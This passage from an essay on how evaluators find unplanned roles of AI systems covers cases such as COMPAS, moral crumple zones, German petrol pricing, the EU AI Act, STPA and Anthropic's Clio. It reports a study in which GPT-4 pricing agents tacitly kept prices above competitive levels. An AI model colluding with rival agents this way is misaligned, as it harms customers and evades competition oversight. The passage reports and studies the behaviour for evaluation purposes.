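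In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few lines with it. When he suggested storing people's conversations to study them, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Weizenbaum had designed and deployed the program himself, and this use appalled him, but its users knew they were confiding in it.

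ELIZA passes the contribution test, since its questions led people to confide in it. This is good evidence that a simple program can elicit trust. But there is only weak evidence that people depended on ELIZA or that it had a lasting role in their lives. The complaints about spying suggest that people valued their privacy, not that they needed the program, and Weizenbaum's anecdotes don't establish that anyone kept confiding in it for long. Evaluators have much better records of today's companion chatbots.

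### A risk score in the courtroom

COMPAS is a risk score, sold by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Wisconsin officials included it in the reports judges read before sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had referred to his high scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also observed that the developers had built COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. The report on Loomis had included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence.

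The developers wanted the score to help manage offenders, the corrections department wanted it to inform the judge about suitable programmes, and the judge cited it in support of a prison term. Because officials chose to give judges the score, this is closer to function creep than to the clinic's case. Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, said in court that he had first wanted to keep the tool out of sentencing but had gradually become less opposed to its use there.

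The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the sentence didn't depend on the score, but the judge was answering a challenge to his own decision. Julia Angwin and colleagues report a different outcome in *Machine Bias* (2016). Paul Zilly's lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in a county jail, but a Wisconsin judge looked at Zilly's score, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. After hearing Brennan's testimony, the judge reduced this to eighteen months and said that he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS, so by his account the score had probably added six months.

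Zilly's case is better evidence of dependence than most evaluators get, but it relies on what a judge believed about his own reasoning. Neither case shows how often the score affected sentences across the state.

### The person who takes the blame

Sometimes a human acquires the unplanned role. Companies often assign someone to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that such people may be blamed for failures they had little control over. Her term compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; they absorb responsibility and so protect the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disengaged and left a confused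 crew to fly the aircraft.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to federal investigators, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

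Any explanation of who bore the legal consequences of the crash has to mention Vasquez, so the contribution test is met. But she was looking at her phone, so some of the blame was hers, and she didn't absorb all of it. Raji and colleagues note that the investigators also cited missing safety measures and an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The company stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving division. If protecting the company was part of the operator's role, Vasquez protected it only in the criminal courts.

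One crash can't meet the persistence test. Elish's argument depends on the same pattern recurring in reactors, aircraft and cars, and she picked her cases because they illustrate it. A systematic count would also have to include accidents in which nobody blamed an operator who had little control.

Elish leaves open whether people fall into this position by accident or by design. The evaluator may not be able to tell from the job description, because a company that wanted a scapegoat would be unlikely to say so there. She could instead look at what the company changed after earlier incidents. If it kept disciplining operators without giving them more time or better warnings, it would be harder to believe that nobody had noticed the arrangement.

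### Petrol prices that no single program raised

In the clinic, an evaluator can find the unplanned role by following one product, but in the German petrol market she could have inspected every product without finding an unplanned role. Stations there have to report their price changes to the authorities, which gives economists an unusually complete record. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study automatic pricing software, which became widely available in 2017.

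The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if its pricing changed suddenly, for example if it began to change prices more often or respond faster to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers relied on whether a station's brand was adopting the software across its network, which local conditions should hardly influence.

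Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it.

Suppose an evaluator had tested the software at one station while a rival across the road still set prices by hand. She would have found no effect on margins and might have concluded that the product was harmless to drivers. A second evaluator could have found the same at the rival's station. The containing system here is the local market, and the capacity to be explained is its ability to keep prices above the level that undercutting would otherwise produce. Each program contributes to this only while the other does, and the resulting higher margins lasted long enough to appear in the data.

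The owners presumably bought the software to make more money, so they intended the higher profit. The study contains no sign that rival owners agreed to stop competing. The way the profit arose was unplanned, and it matters to drivers and competition authorities.

Economists disagree about the mechanism. Assad and colleagues found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that learning isn't necessary. If a program can match any price cut within minutes, its rival gains little from cutting, and prices can stay high without anything like an agreement. The year's delay fits the learning explanation better, but the researchers could observe only the stations' prices, not the programs.

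In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. In each round, an agent received the history of prices and profits and its own notes from earlier rounds. The instructions told it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with a rival, but prices still settled above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The agents' notes expressed concern about price wars, and the researchers found evidence that this concern contributed to the high prices.

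GPT-4 is now an old model, and a simulated market has no new entrants or angry customers. But the set-up shows that a useful test of pricing software needs at least two sellers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which discusses tacit collusion in energy markets, defines emergent behaviour as whole-system behaviour that arises from interaction and can't be deduced from the separate components. It adds that good behaviour by each component doesn't guarantee a good result overall.

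### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Someone might conclude from the petrol case that high prices were the software's purpose all along. Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and control systems, had a maxim to this effect: the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 lecture he called it a better starting point for understanding a system than the good intentions people attribute to it.

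The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital's staff try to cure as many people as they can, but curing cancer is hard. The buses exist to move people, and the emissions are a side effect. Alexander also looked at how people used the maxim on social media. Most simply praised it, and those who applied it usually picked an institution's worst result and declared that this must be its real aim.

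Many readers defended a weaker claim, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) summarised the following month. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider that it may succeed at a hidden purpose that matters more. Alexander agreed but still objected to the original wording.

In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, readers illustrated the weaker claim with a cat that catches the occasional mouse. If its owner keeps feeding it generously while mice chew through every bag of rice, she probably doesn't keep it to catch mice. How people respond to a failure is often better evidence of their aims than the failure itself. This also answers the hospital example, since doctors keep looking for better treatments.

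Another reader, citing the philosophers' several accounts of function, pointed out that the maxim is absurd only if "purpose" has to mean intention. A harder objection to answer is that systems do many things, and the maxim gives no way to rank them. Diesel buses produce both journeys and emissions, so one reader concluded that we could identify which is the purpose only by looking at intentions.

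The dependence test distinguishes carrying passengers from emitting exhaust without considering anyone's intentions. If the city switched to electric buses, passengers would still get to work, and nobody would try to replace the lost exhaust. If the buses kept running but stopped taking passengers, people would be looking for another way to travel by the next morning.

Beer's maxim is therefore useful for listing candidates, because it directs attention to results that the system's official description doesn't mention. The three tests shorten the list. Neither step establishes that anyone wanted the result, and treating higher petrol prices as proof of a conspiracy would be the kind of inference Alexander objected to.

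### Holding a role and doing it well

An AI system can have a role that many people depend on and still be very bad at it. Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product described as AI, machine learning or data-driven failed and did harm. The cases are a useful record of how institutions come to rely on software that nobody has checked, but they are too old to show how accurate today's systems are.

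Michigan used a program called MIDAS to identify fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits, and it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. MIDAS detected no fraud in those cases, so under the contribution test, fraud detection was not its role there. It did select the people whom the state would pursue, and they were harmed because it selected them without detecting fraud.

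In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to detect people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. Of 58,459 British tests, it classed 97 percent as suspicious, including 58 percent as invalid. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas based on them. In Idaho, a formula built on faulty data cut support for people with disabilities, and the officials who heard their appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Institutions can keep relying on such systems because the people who might notice a fault have no means of acting on it.

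Raji and colleagues also found it difficult to define "working". A product might count as working if it is fit for its intended use or if it lives up to the vendor's claims, but they find both definitions incomplete. They find a third definition, meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product, too broad because it takes in wider ethical concerns. The first two definitions don't help with an unplanned role, because nobody intended the use and the vendor made no claims about it.

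The clinic also has no clear standard for judging how well the summariser orders replies. To set one, it would have to decide which messages count as urgent and how soon they should get an answer. It never needed to decide either while the nurses worked through the inbox in order of arrival.

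## Where expert judgement enters

A nurse and a vendor can agree on every fact about the clinic's summariser and still disagree about what it is for, because they made different choices before looking at the facts. Anyone who attributes a function has to choose the containing system, which of its capacities to explain, how detailed a description to give, how to divide the system into parts, and when an explanation is good enough. Cummins's definition includes these choices but gives no rule for making them.

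### Five choices in one clinic

Suppose the clinic belongs to a hospital, and the hospital asks an engineer from the vendor, a nurse who answers messages, and its own lawyer what the summariser does at the clinic.

| | Engineer | Nurse | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Containing system** | The product | The message service | The whole hospital |
| **Capacity to explain** | Producing short, accurate summaries | Reaching the sickest patients first | Proving afterwards what staff knew about a patient, and when |
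| **Grain** | Which words of a message survive into the summary | Which patients look urgent at a glance | Whether clinical information reached a member of staff |
| **Parts** | Prompt, model, filters | Inbox, summaries, colleagues | Vendor, hospital, individual employees |
| **Good enough when** | It predicts the summaries of new messages | It tells her what to watch out for | It survives questioning by the other side's expert |

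Whether the summariser saves any work can depend on the choice of containing system. Suppose it saves the nurses two hours of reading a day, but some patients get replies that miss the point, and the hospital's switchboard spends two hours a day on their calls. The tool then saves labour within the message service, but across the hospital it only moves labour from the nurses to the switchboard staff. A manager responsible only for the clinic's budget will probably take the message service as the containing system without noticing that she has made a choice.

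The lawyer's choice of capacity matters if a patient sues after a heart attack, though it may seem odd to the nurse. The hospital will then have to show what the nurse could see when she opened someone else's message instead, and a stored summary is good evidence of that even if the summary was wrong. The engineer, who is explaining accuracy, would have no reason to notice this role.

The level of detail in a description affects how general or specialised a system seems. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token predictions", and it looks less general-purpose with each step down. The finest description, "next-token predictions", applies equally to the clinic's use and the court office's.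 A description can also be too coarse. "Passes clinical information to staff" is true of a summary that opens with chest pain and of one that ends with it, although that difference kept a patient waiting until evening. It therefore makes sense to use the coarsest description that still separates the cases of interest.

How people divide a system into parts depends on which features they think matter. Dividing a grandfather clock into gears, weights, a face and a cabinet seems natural, even to someone who doesn't know what a clock is for. But Dewhurst and Isaac argue in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* that one could just as well divide it into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden pieces. Someone who wanted a doorstop would care about different features. In the clinic, the engineer treats the prompt as one part of the product. If the clinic's manager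 wrote two sentences of it, the lawyer will want to count those separately, much as the Shanghai court separated what AlienChat's developers had added from the model they had built on.

People also stop looking for an explanation at different points. Suppose the engineer can correctly predict, for 95 percent of hazardous messages, whether the summary will mention the hazard. She might reasonably stop there. But with about sixteen hazardous messages a day, her predictions would be wrong for about four patients in a working week, and the nurse would want to know what those four had in common.

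### Do functions depend on who is asking?

Craver generalised from choices like these in a 2013 chapter, arguing that any description of a function ultimately depends on an observer's decisions about what matters in the system. This view is called perspectivalism. Dewhurst and Isaac read him as saying that the world contains causal relationships but no true functions, and so no standards that a thing has to meet regardless of anyone's interests. On this reading, a heart in cardiac arrest fails only relative to our interest in circulation.

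Craver has also defended the view that the nested levels of mechanisms are real. Dewhurst and Isaac argue that nobody can consistently hold both views:

1. To attribute a function to a part, an investigator picks out some of its causal interactions as the inputs and outputs that matter.
2. According to Craver and William Bechtel, causes act only between things on the same level. A whole doesn't act on its own parts, because it consists of them.
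3. The choice of function therefore fixes which things share a level, and so which lie above or below them.
4. If functions depend on perspective, levels do too.

Their example comes from the brain. Neuroscientists usually explain that one neuron makes another fire through chemicals that pass between them at a synapse. The two neurons interact, so they are on the same level. But neurons that fire together also create an electric field, which can alter the timing of a single neuron's firing. In one experiment, slow waves of activity spread through hippocampal tissue even after researchers had cut it to rule out signals through synapses. The field arises from a group of neurons, so it is one level above them. The neuron it acts on must be on the same level as the field, because the two interact. If that neuron's partner at the synapse belongs to the group, the two neurons are on the same level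 in the first explanation but on different levels in the second.

Similarly, an explanation of how messages get answered places the clinic's nurses side by side. But a nurse may also slow down when the team's backlog looks short, and that backlog results from the whole team's work. An evaluator whose chart has the model at the bottom, the product above it and the workplace at the top may need a different chart for her next question.

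Philosophers who believe in real functions can reply that natural selection favoured signalling at synapses but not the effects of the field, so the first set of levels is the real one. A perspectivalist can't say this, because she doesn't consider any function more proper than another. Dewhurst and Isaac end in disagreement, with one giving up real levels and the other resuming the search for real functions.

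The perspectivalist can still accept that causes and parts are real, so a function can be relative to a choice without being arbitrary. The distance to the clinic depends on the starting point, but once someone names one, anyone can measure it on a map. The lawyer chose to explain how the hospital can prove what its staff knew. Whether the summariser contributes to that depends on whether the hospital keeps the summaries and records when nurses open them. If the software deletes the summaries every night, the lawyer is wrong by her own standard, and the engineer and the nurse could both correct her.

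Some of the choices also suit a purpose better than others. A vendor that draws the boundary around its product may correctly measure the accuracy of its summaries but not learn who waits until evening. A hospital can't decide from facts alone whether to care more about waiting times or lawsuits, but people who disagree about that can still agree on a claim that includes the choices. All three could check this claim, for example: "On weekdays, the summariser helps this clinic's nurses to answer urgent messages first, by putting signs of urgency where they look."

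### Use plans and the evidence behind them

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, made justification part of their account of what it takes to ascribe a function. Their theory centres on the use plan, a series of actions with an artifact that leads to some goal. The vendor's plan for the summariser is to read the two lines and open the full message only if something is missing. On their account, a person ascribes the function of doing φ to an artifact, relative to a use plan, if three conditions hold:

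- she believes that the artifact can φ when people carry out the plan, and that this helps the plan to succeed;
- she can justify both beliefs by experience, by other people's testimony or by scientific knowledge;
- the people who developed the plan chose the artifact for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

The first condition excludes curing as a function of placebos, because a doctor who hands them out doesn't believe they can cure. The second excludes bringing luck as a function of horseshoes, because people who hang them up typically can't justify the belief that this works. The third excludes setting off leaking gas as a function of light switches, because nobody chose them for that.

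Under the third condition, ordering the replies was not a function of the clinic's summariser while each nurse was just drawn to the alarming summaries, because nobody had developed a plan. It could have become one on the day a senior nurse told a newcomer to scan the column for worrying words. That is a clearer date than most accounts provide. But the patients depended on the summaries just as much the day before, so an evaluator who waited for a plan would identify the role too late.

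In *Assigning functions to medical technologies*, Mebius (2016) objects to the second condition because medicine has learned not to rely on testimony. In the 1990s, surgeons began injecting cement into fractured vertebrae to relieve pain. Many reported remarkable results, which they attributed to the cement stabilising the bone, reducing mechanical stress and destroying nerve endings. Medicare began paying for the operation in 2001, and surgeons in the United States performed it about 24,000 times in 2004. In 2009, two trials found that it worked no better than a sham operation. Experts had also advised giving the drugs encainide and flecainide after heart attacks to prevent deaths, until a trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

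Much like those surgeons, an engineer who has found the attention head that carries "chest" into the summary has a plausible mechanism and perhaps some satisfied customers.

Mebius also objects that the theory does not distinguish degrees of capacity. Under the theory, a viral test that is right 97 times in 100 has the capacity to detect the virus, but so does one that is right once in 100. Before ascribing a medical function, Mebius would require clinical evidence that the technology does more good than harm, suits the patients and is the best option available. The last requirement seems too strict. A test that comes second to a newer one still has the function of detecting the virus, and a hospital may keep it in reserve. Mebius's standard is better suited to choosing what a hospital should rely on than to identifying a technology's function.

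Testimony is also more useful for some questions than for others. A nurse who says that she looks for alarming words is probably right about how she works, but she is a poor judge of whether this shortens the wait for urgent patients, because she doesn't see how long they would have waited otherwise.

### When a stated purpose has legal force

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) makes some of the five choices for everybody else. The definition of intended purpose that Ferrario quotes includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its documents. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose appears on a list in the Act, which covers areas such as policing, education and essential services. The list includes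 triage of emergency patients but not summarising messages, so the same model could be part of a high-risk system in an emergency department and an ordinary one in the clinic.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse doesn't require bad faith. The nurses' habit of starting with the worrying summaries might well qualify, since it is easy to guess that people with a full inbox would do this. But the duty to assess such misuse belongs to providers of high-risk systems, and the summariser isn't high-risk by its stated purpose. A modest statement of purpose can therefore relieve a vendor of the duty to look for other uses.

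Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties: selling another company's system under its own name, substantially modifying it, and repurposing it for a high-risk use. Suppose the clinic's manager writes a procedure telling nurses to answer messages in the order the summaries suggest. A lawyer would have to judge whether ordering an inbox that sometimes includes messages about heart attacks counts as emergency triage. If it does, the clinic may have repurposed the product. If the manager writes nothing down, it is harder to say that anyone changed the product's purpose. The clinic may therefore have a legal reason not to document the nurses' reliance on the summaries, which the vendor needs to know about.

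None of this has been fully tested, because the timetable keeps changing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part, was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028. Mills reports that the duties for most of the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027.

When the system itself changes, the old assessment may no longer hold. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under Ferrario's proposed test, a system remains the same if it keeps its technical function, the commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the overall level at which it meets them.

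During the outbreak, the provider of the hospital's triage system added fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. These changes altered the system's commitments, so under the test it did not remain the same system unless the original assessment had allowed for the changes. The clinicians who thought it was a different system were probably right. The airport dispute depends on whether speed was one of the commitments. If it was not, the faster system's speed is no reason to treat it as a different system.

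Ferrario's test makes expert judgement easier to inspect but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to decide which commitments belong on the list and how to weigh them. If scores had to match exactly, a tiny dip in accuracy would count as a new system, so Ferrario suggests grouping scores into a few broad levels. Setting the boundaries between those levels also takes judgement. Ferrario accepts that the weights will vary with the context and the designer, and asks providers to declare and justify them. Ferrario also wants providers to document more than the technical function, and to list and discuss uses they do not permit. ChatGPT generates text, for example, but people may treat it as a therapist or a stern reviewer.

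American law on medical devices relies on a different kind of evidence. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. Officials can infer this intent from what those people say, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. If the summariser's label called it a reading aid but sales staff showed clinics how to spot heart attacks with it, the demonstrations would count as evidence of its intended use. A 2021 amendment clarified that a firm doesn't intend an unapproved use of an approved or cleared device merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. So the summariser would probably not gain a new intended use if its vendor only heard about the nurses' habit, but it might if the vendor began to advertise that use.

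### Asking people before release

The choices behind an attribution are easier to discuss before anyone has a result to defend. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to make them with the people who will use a system, answer for it or live with its effects. A team first gathers documents, lists those people, and sets out the system's purpose and the likely variants of its use. It then collects their concerns through interviews, workshops and surveys, groups the concerns under clearly defined headings, and works out how the system could cause each outcome. The result is a "Context Brief", which connects each concern to something an evaluator can observe.

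The team's example is an invented rail operator with 1,000 employees that buys software to rank job applicants. One concern is whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills. The team calls this "over-reliance" and proposes to find out how often recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. Testing the software alone can answer some questions, but it can't reveal over-reliance under time pressure, because that happens only when real recruiters are in a hurry.

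The brief for the rail operator includes an emerging habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates by default. This closely resembles the nurses' habit, so the method can record such habits. But Holmes and colleagues wrote the example themselves, so it doesn't show that interviews at a real company would reveal the habit. They also warn that company documents are often incomplete and that many organisations lack people with the skills to run the process.

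Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, tried a structured method with experts. They sent 17 people in American financial services a one-page worksheet with spaces for the use case, the sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and measures of success. Two researchers discussed the worksheet with two to four experts from the same organisation in meetings that typically lasted an hour. The experts named six uses, including writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions.

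The researchers then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to expand the six uses into 107 scenarios for testing. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a story for each scenario with an objective for the testers. Two researchers checked the output of each step before the model built on it. The researchers have not yet shown that these scenarios reveal more problems than a list written some other way, or tested their checklist for deciding when a scenario is ready.

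Safety engineers start from what could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), as *E-LENS* (2025) outlines it, analysts work from unacceptable losses back to their causes. In the clinic, the steps might go as follows:

1. Name the losses. A patient suffers lasting harm because a reply came too late.
2. Name the hazards, which are states that could lead to a loss. An urgent message lies unread while nurses answer routine ones.
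3. Draw the control structure, showing who directs what and what information they receive. The manager directs the nurses, the nurses decide which message to answer, and the summaries inform that decision.
4. Look for unsafe control actions. Someone may fail to act, act when she shouldn't, act too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon. Here, a nurse answers a request for a form before a message about chest pain.
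5. Find scenarios that would cause them. The summary opens with a request for an appointment, and the nurse reads only the first few words.
6. Turn the scenarios into safety requirements. The summary must open with any warning symptom, or a nurse must open every message within an hour.

The summariser still meets its specification after the change of style, but the analyst found the danger because she based the third step on how the nurses actually work. If she had copied the clinic's official procedure, the analysis would have shown the nurses answering messages in order of arrival, with the summaries having no influence on that order.

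*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to several AI systems and relied on judgement at the same points. Analysts had to decide what counted as a loss, where to draw the boundary, which components acted as controllers and what made an action unsafe. For an image-generating model, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants before starting. The lead author carried out the steps in every case and co-authors reviewed the work, so the cases don't show whether another analyst would have found the same hazards.

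STPA identifies ways for harm to happen without estimating how likely they are. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) want risk estimates to account for people and organisations as well as technology. They describe the danger of complacency, which can arise when inattentive operators use a very reliable AI system, and which nobody would find by examining either alone. They propose adjusting the usual risk estimate by a score between 0 and 2 for how well the technology, operators and organisation fit together. A score above 1 means that a poor fit increases the risk. They leave open exactly how to calculate the score, so two assessors could look at the same training programme and safety culture, and one could give a score above 1 and the other a score below it.

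### What experts disagree about, and what they miss

The evidence on how far experts agree is better in the related field of software usability testing, where evaluators also look for problems that depend on how others will use a product. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several evaluators examined the same system by the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent across the studies. Experienced evaluators disagreed too, about severe problems as well as trivial ones.

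The figures may not apply to the functions of AI systems, but they are a good reason to distrust one expert's list. Several people should make their lists separately before they meet, since a group discussion can hide how much the lists differ. Their disagreements are also useful. The engineer and the nurse may name different roles because they drew different boundaries, and then both can be right. If they drew the same boundaries and still disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the clinic.

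Agreement can also result from a shared blind spot. All six uses that the financial experts described to Choong and colleagues were internal to the company. The researchers suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss customers, or that a cautious industry avoids customer-facing uses. All 107 scenarios came from those six uses. Expanding a list this way adds detail, but it can't be relied on to add a kind of use that nobody mentioned at the start.

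Experts are also badly placed to see roles that take effect far from where they work. Banks report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but Choong and colleagues note that it is difficult to connect these reports with what law enforcement later achieves. If investigators came to rely on the phrasing of AI-written reports to decide which cases to open, the bank's experts might never find out. The owners of two competing petrol stations would have the same difficulty, since each knows only their own pricing program.

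Informal habits are even harder to identify. Holmes and colleagues expect that people will usually reveal workarounds and time pressure only in direct conversation, because nobody writes them down. But people can't describe a habit they haven't formed yet. An interviewer who visited the clinic a week before the summariser was introduced would have met nurses who answered messages in order of arrival and expected to keep doing so.

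## Finding roles in records of use

Once people have used an AI system for a while, evaluators can study how they used it instead of relying on how they expected to use it. Companies store conversations with their chatbots, and users describe their own conversations on forums and in surveys. There is too much of this to read, so researchers use language models to sort it. A model can count how many conversations fall into each category on a list, or it can group similar conversations so that an analyst can identify what each group has in common. Grouping is better for finding roles that nobody thought to list.

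### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool of that name with which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, groups its users' conversations. It works in four steps:

1. Extract facets. A facet is an attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its length or what the user wanted. A simple program can count the turns. To find out what the user wanted, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it in one or two sentences.
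2. Cluster the answers. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm then divides the embeddings into clusters, so that each is closer to the average of its own cluster than to the average of any other. There may be thousands of clusters.
3. Describe the clusters. A language model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and a short description that fit only the cluster.
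4. Build a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to one of them. It repeats this until an analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down.

For example, one user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' quarrel with England. Clio put it in a cluster about answering or creating multiple-choice questions on history and politics, within a broad category of academic and educational work. The user's message included the words "(1 Point)", so the question may have come from a test someone was taking. The model's answer left out this detail, which was the best clue to what the chatbot was being used for.

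Clustering, description and the hierarchy can all reveal a category that nobody anticipated. In a million conversations from October 2024, Clio found clusters of requests for Claude to interpret dreams and to run tabletop role-playing games. However, some facets have a fixed set of answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how worrying a conversation is, or whether it concerns American politics. These reveal only what the analyst chose to look for. Open questions also affect the result, since the same conversations would fall into different clusters if the model described how users write their prompts instead of what they want done.

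In an ordinary run, the analysts don't see the conversations. The model leaves private details out of its answers and later out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any that still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10 percent of the conversations, 1.5 percent of the answers and none of the cluster descriptions. These protections would also keep an evaluator from finding a role that existed in only one small clinic, because Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify a business of 15 people.

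For safety investigations, Anthropic relaxes these protections and lets a few authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. One such run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together. As with the German petrol stations, an evaluator examining one case at a time would have found nothing.

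The accuracy reported for Clio reflects how well it counts conversations on known topics more than how well it discovers new ones. The researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics. Clio grouped them into its own clusters, then assigned each cluster to a topic from the list. It put 94 percent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 percent.

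When Clio also had to generate the broad categories, the researchers judged the results by inspecting them. Most were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst interested in politics would be unlikely to look. A stricter test of discovery would hide an unusual use among ordinary conversations and record how often analysts noticed it.

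People also checked the separate steps. They found that 96 percent of 200 summaries were accurate, and that on average 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations about several topics. This could cause unplanned roles to be missed, since a person may start confiding in a chatbot in the middle of a conversation about a spreadsheet.

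The method is cheap to run. The researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting the facets. At that rate, sorting a year of the clinic's 73,000 messages would cost about $36. But the published results cover only people with free or Pro accounts on Claude's own website. They leave out businesses that build Claude into their products, so a tool like the clinic's summariser would not appear in them.

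### Messages and forum posts

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted how many messages fell into each of 24 categories that the researchers had fixed in advance. The study took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

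The model also classified each message by whether it was likely to be part of somebody's job. Messages unrelated to work rose from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1.9 billion a year later, or from 53 to 73 percent of the total. Work messages more than tripled over the same period. New users accounted for little of the shift. It came mainly from existing users changing their habits, so the role ChatGPT has in someone's life can change long after they sign up.

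Only 1.9 percent of the messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4 percent were games and role play. But according to IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025), therapy and companionship came second in Harvard Business Review's 2024 ranking of generative AI uses, behind generating ideas, and first in 2025.

Prevención Integral's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Marc Zao-Sanders, who compiles the ranking, explains the method. Zao-Sanders read posts on Reddit and Quora, along with articles that mentioned specific uses, and added each relevant post to the tally for its category. The final order depended on experts' judgments of each use's usefulness and impact. The top-ranked use therefore isn't necessarily the one with the most posts, let alone the most common one.

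Chatterji and colleagues think the ranking probably rests on an unrepresentative sample, and the sample surely is unrepresentative of how often people do something. But the ranking and their own findings can both be accurate about what they measured, because people are more likely to post about some uses than others. Suppose that 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users confide in it and the other 98,000 use it for tasks such as editing letters. If one in 20 of those who confide posts about it, and one in 2,000 of the others posts about their tasks, there will be 100 posts about confiding and 49 about everything else. Two-thirds of the posts would then be about confiding, although only 2 percent of users do it.

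By July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or more than 2.5 billion a day, so even a 1.9 percent share is about 47 million messages a day. Those could come from 47 million people who each send one a day or from fewer than a million who each send 50.

The 1.9 percent figure is less certain than it looks, partly because a message about panic attacks might fall under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", another of the 24 categories. The sample also leaves out users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, and conversations that users had deleted, which may include some of the most personal ones. It doesn't cover other chatbots, including companion apps.

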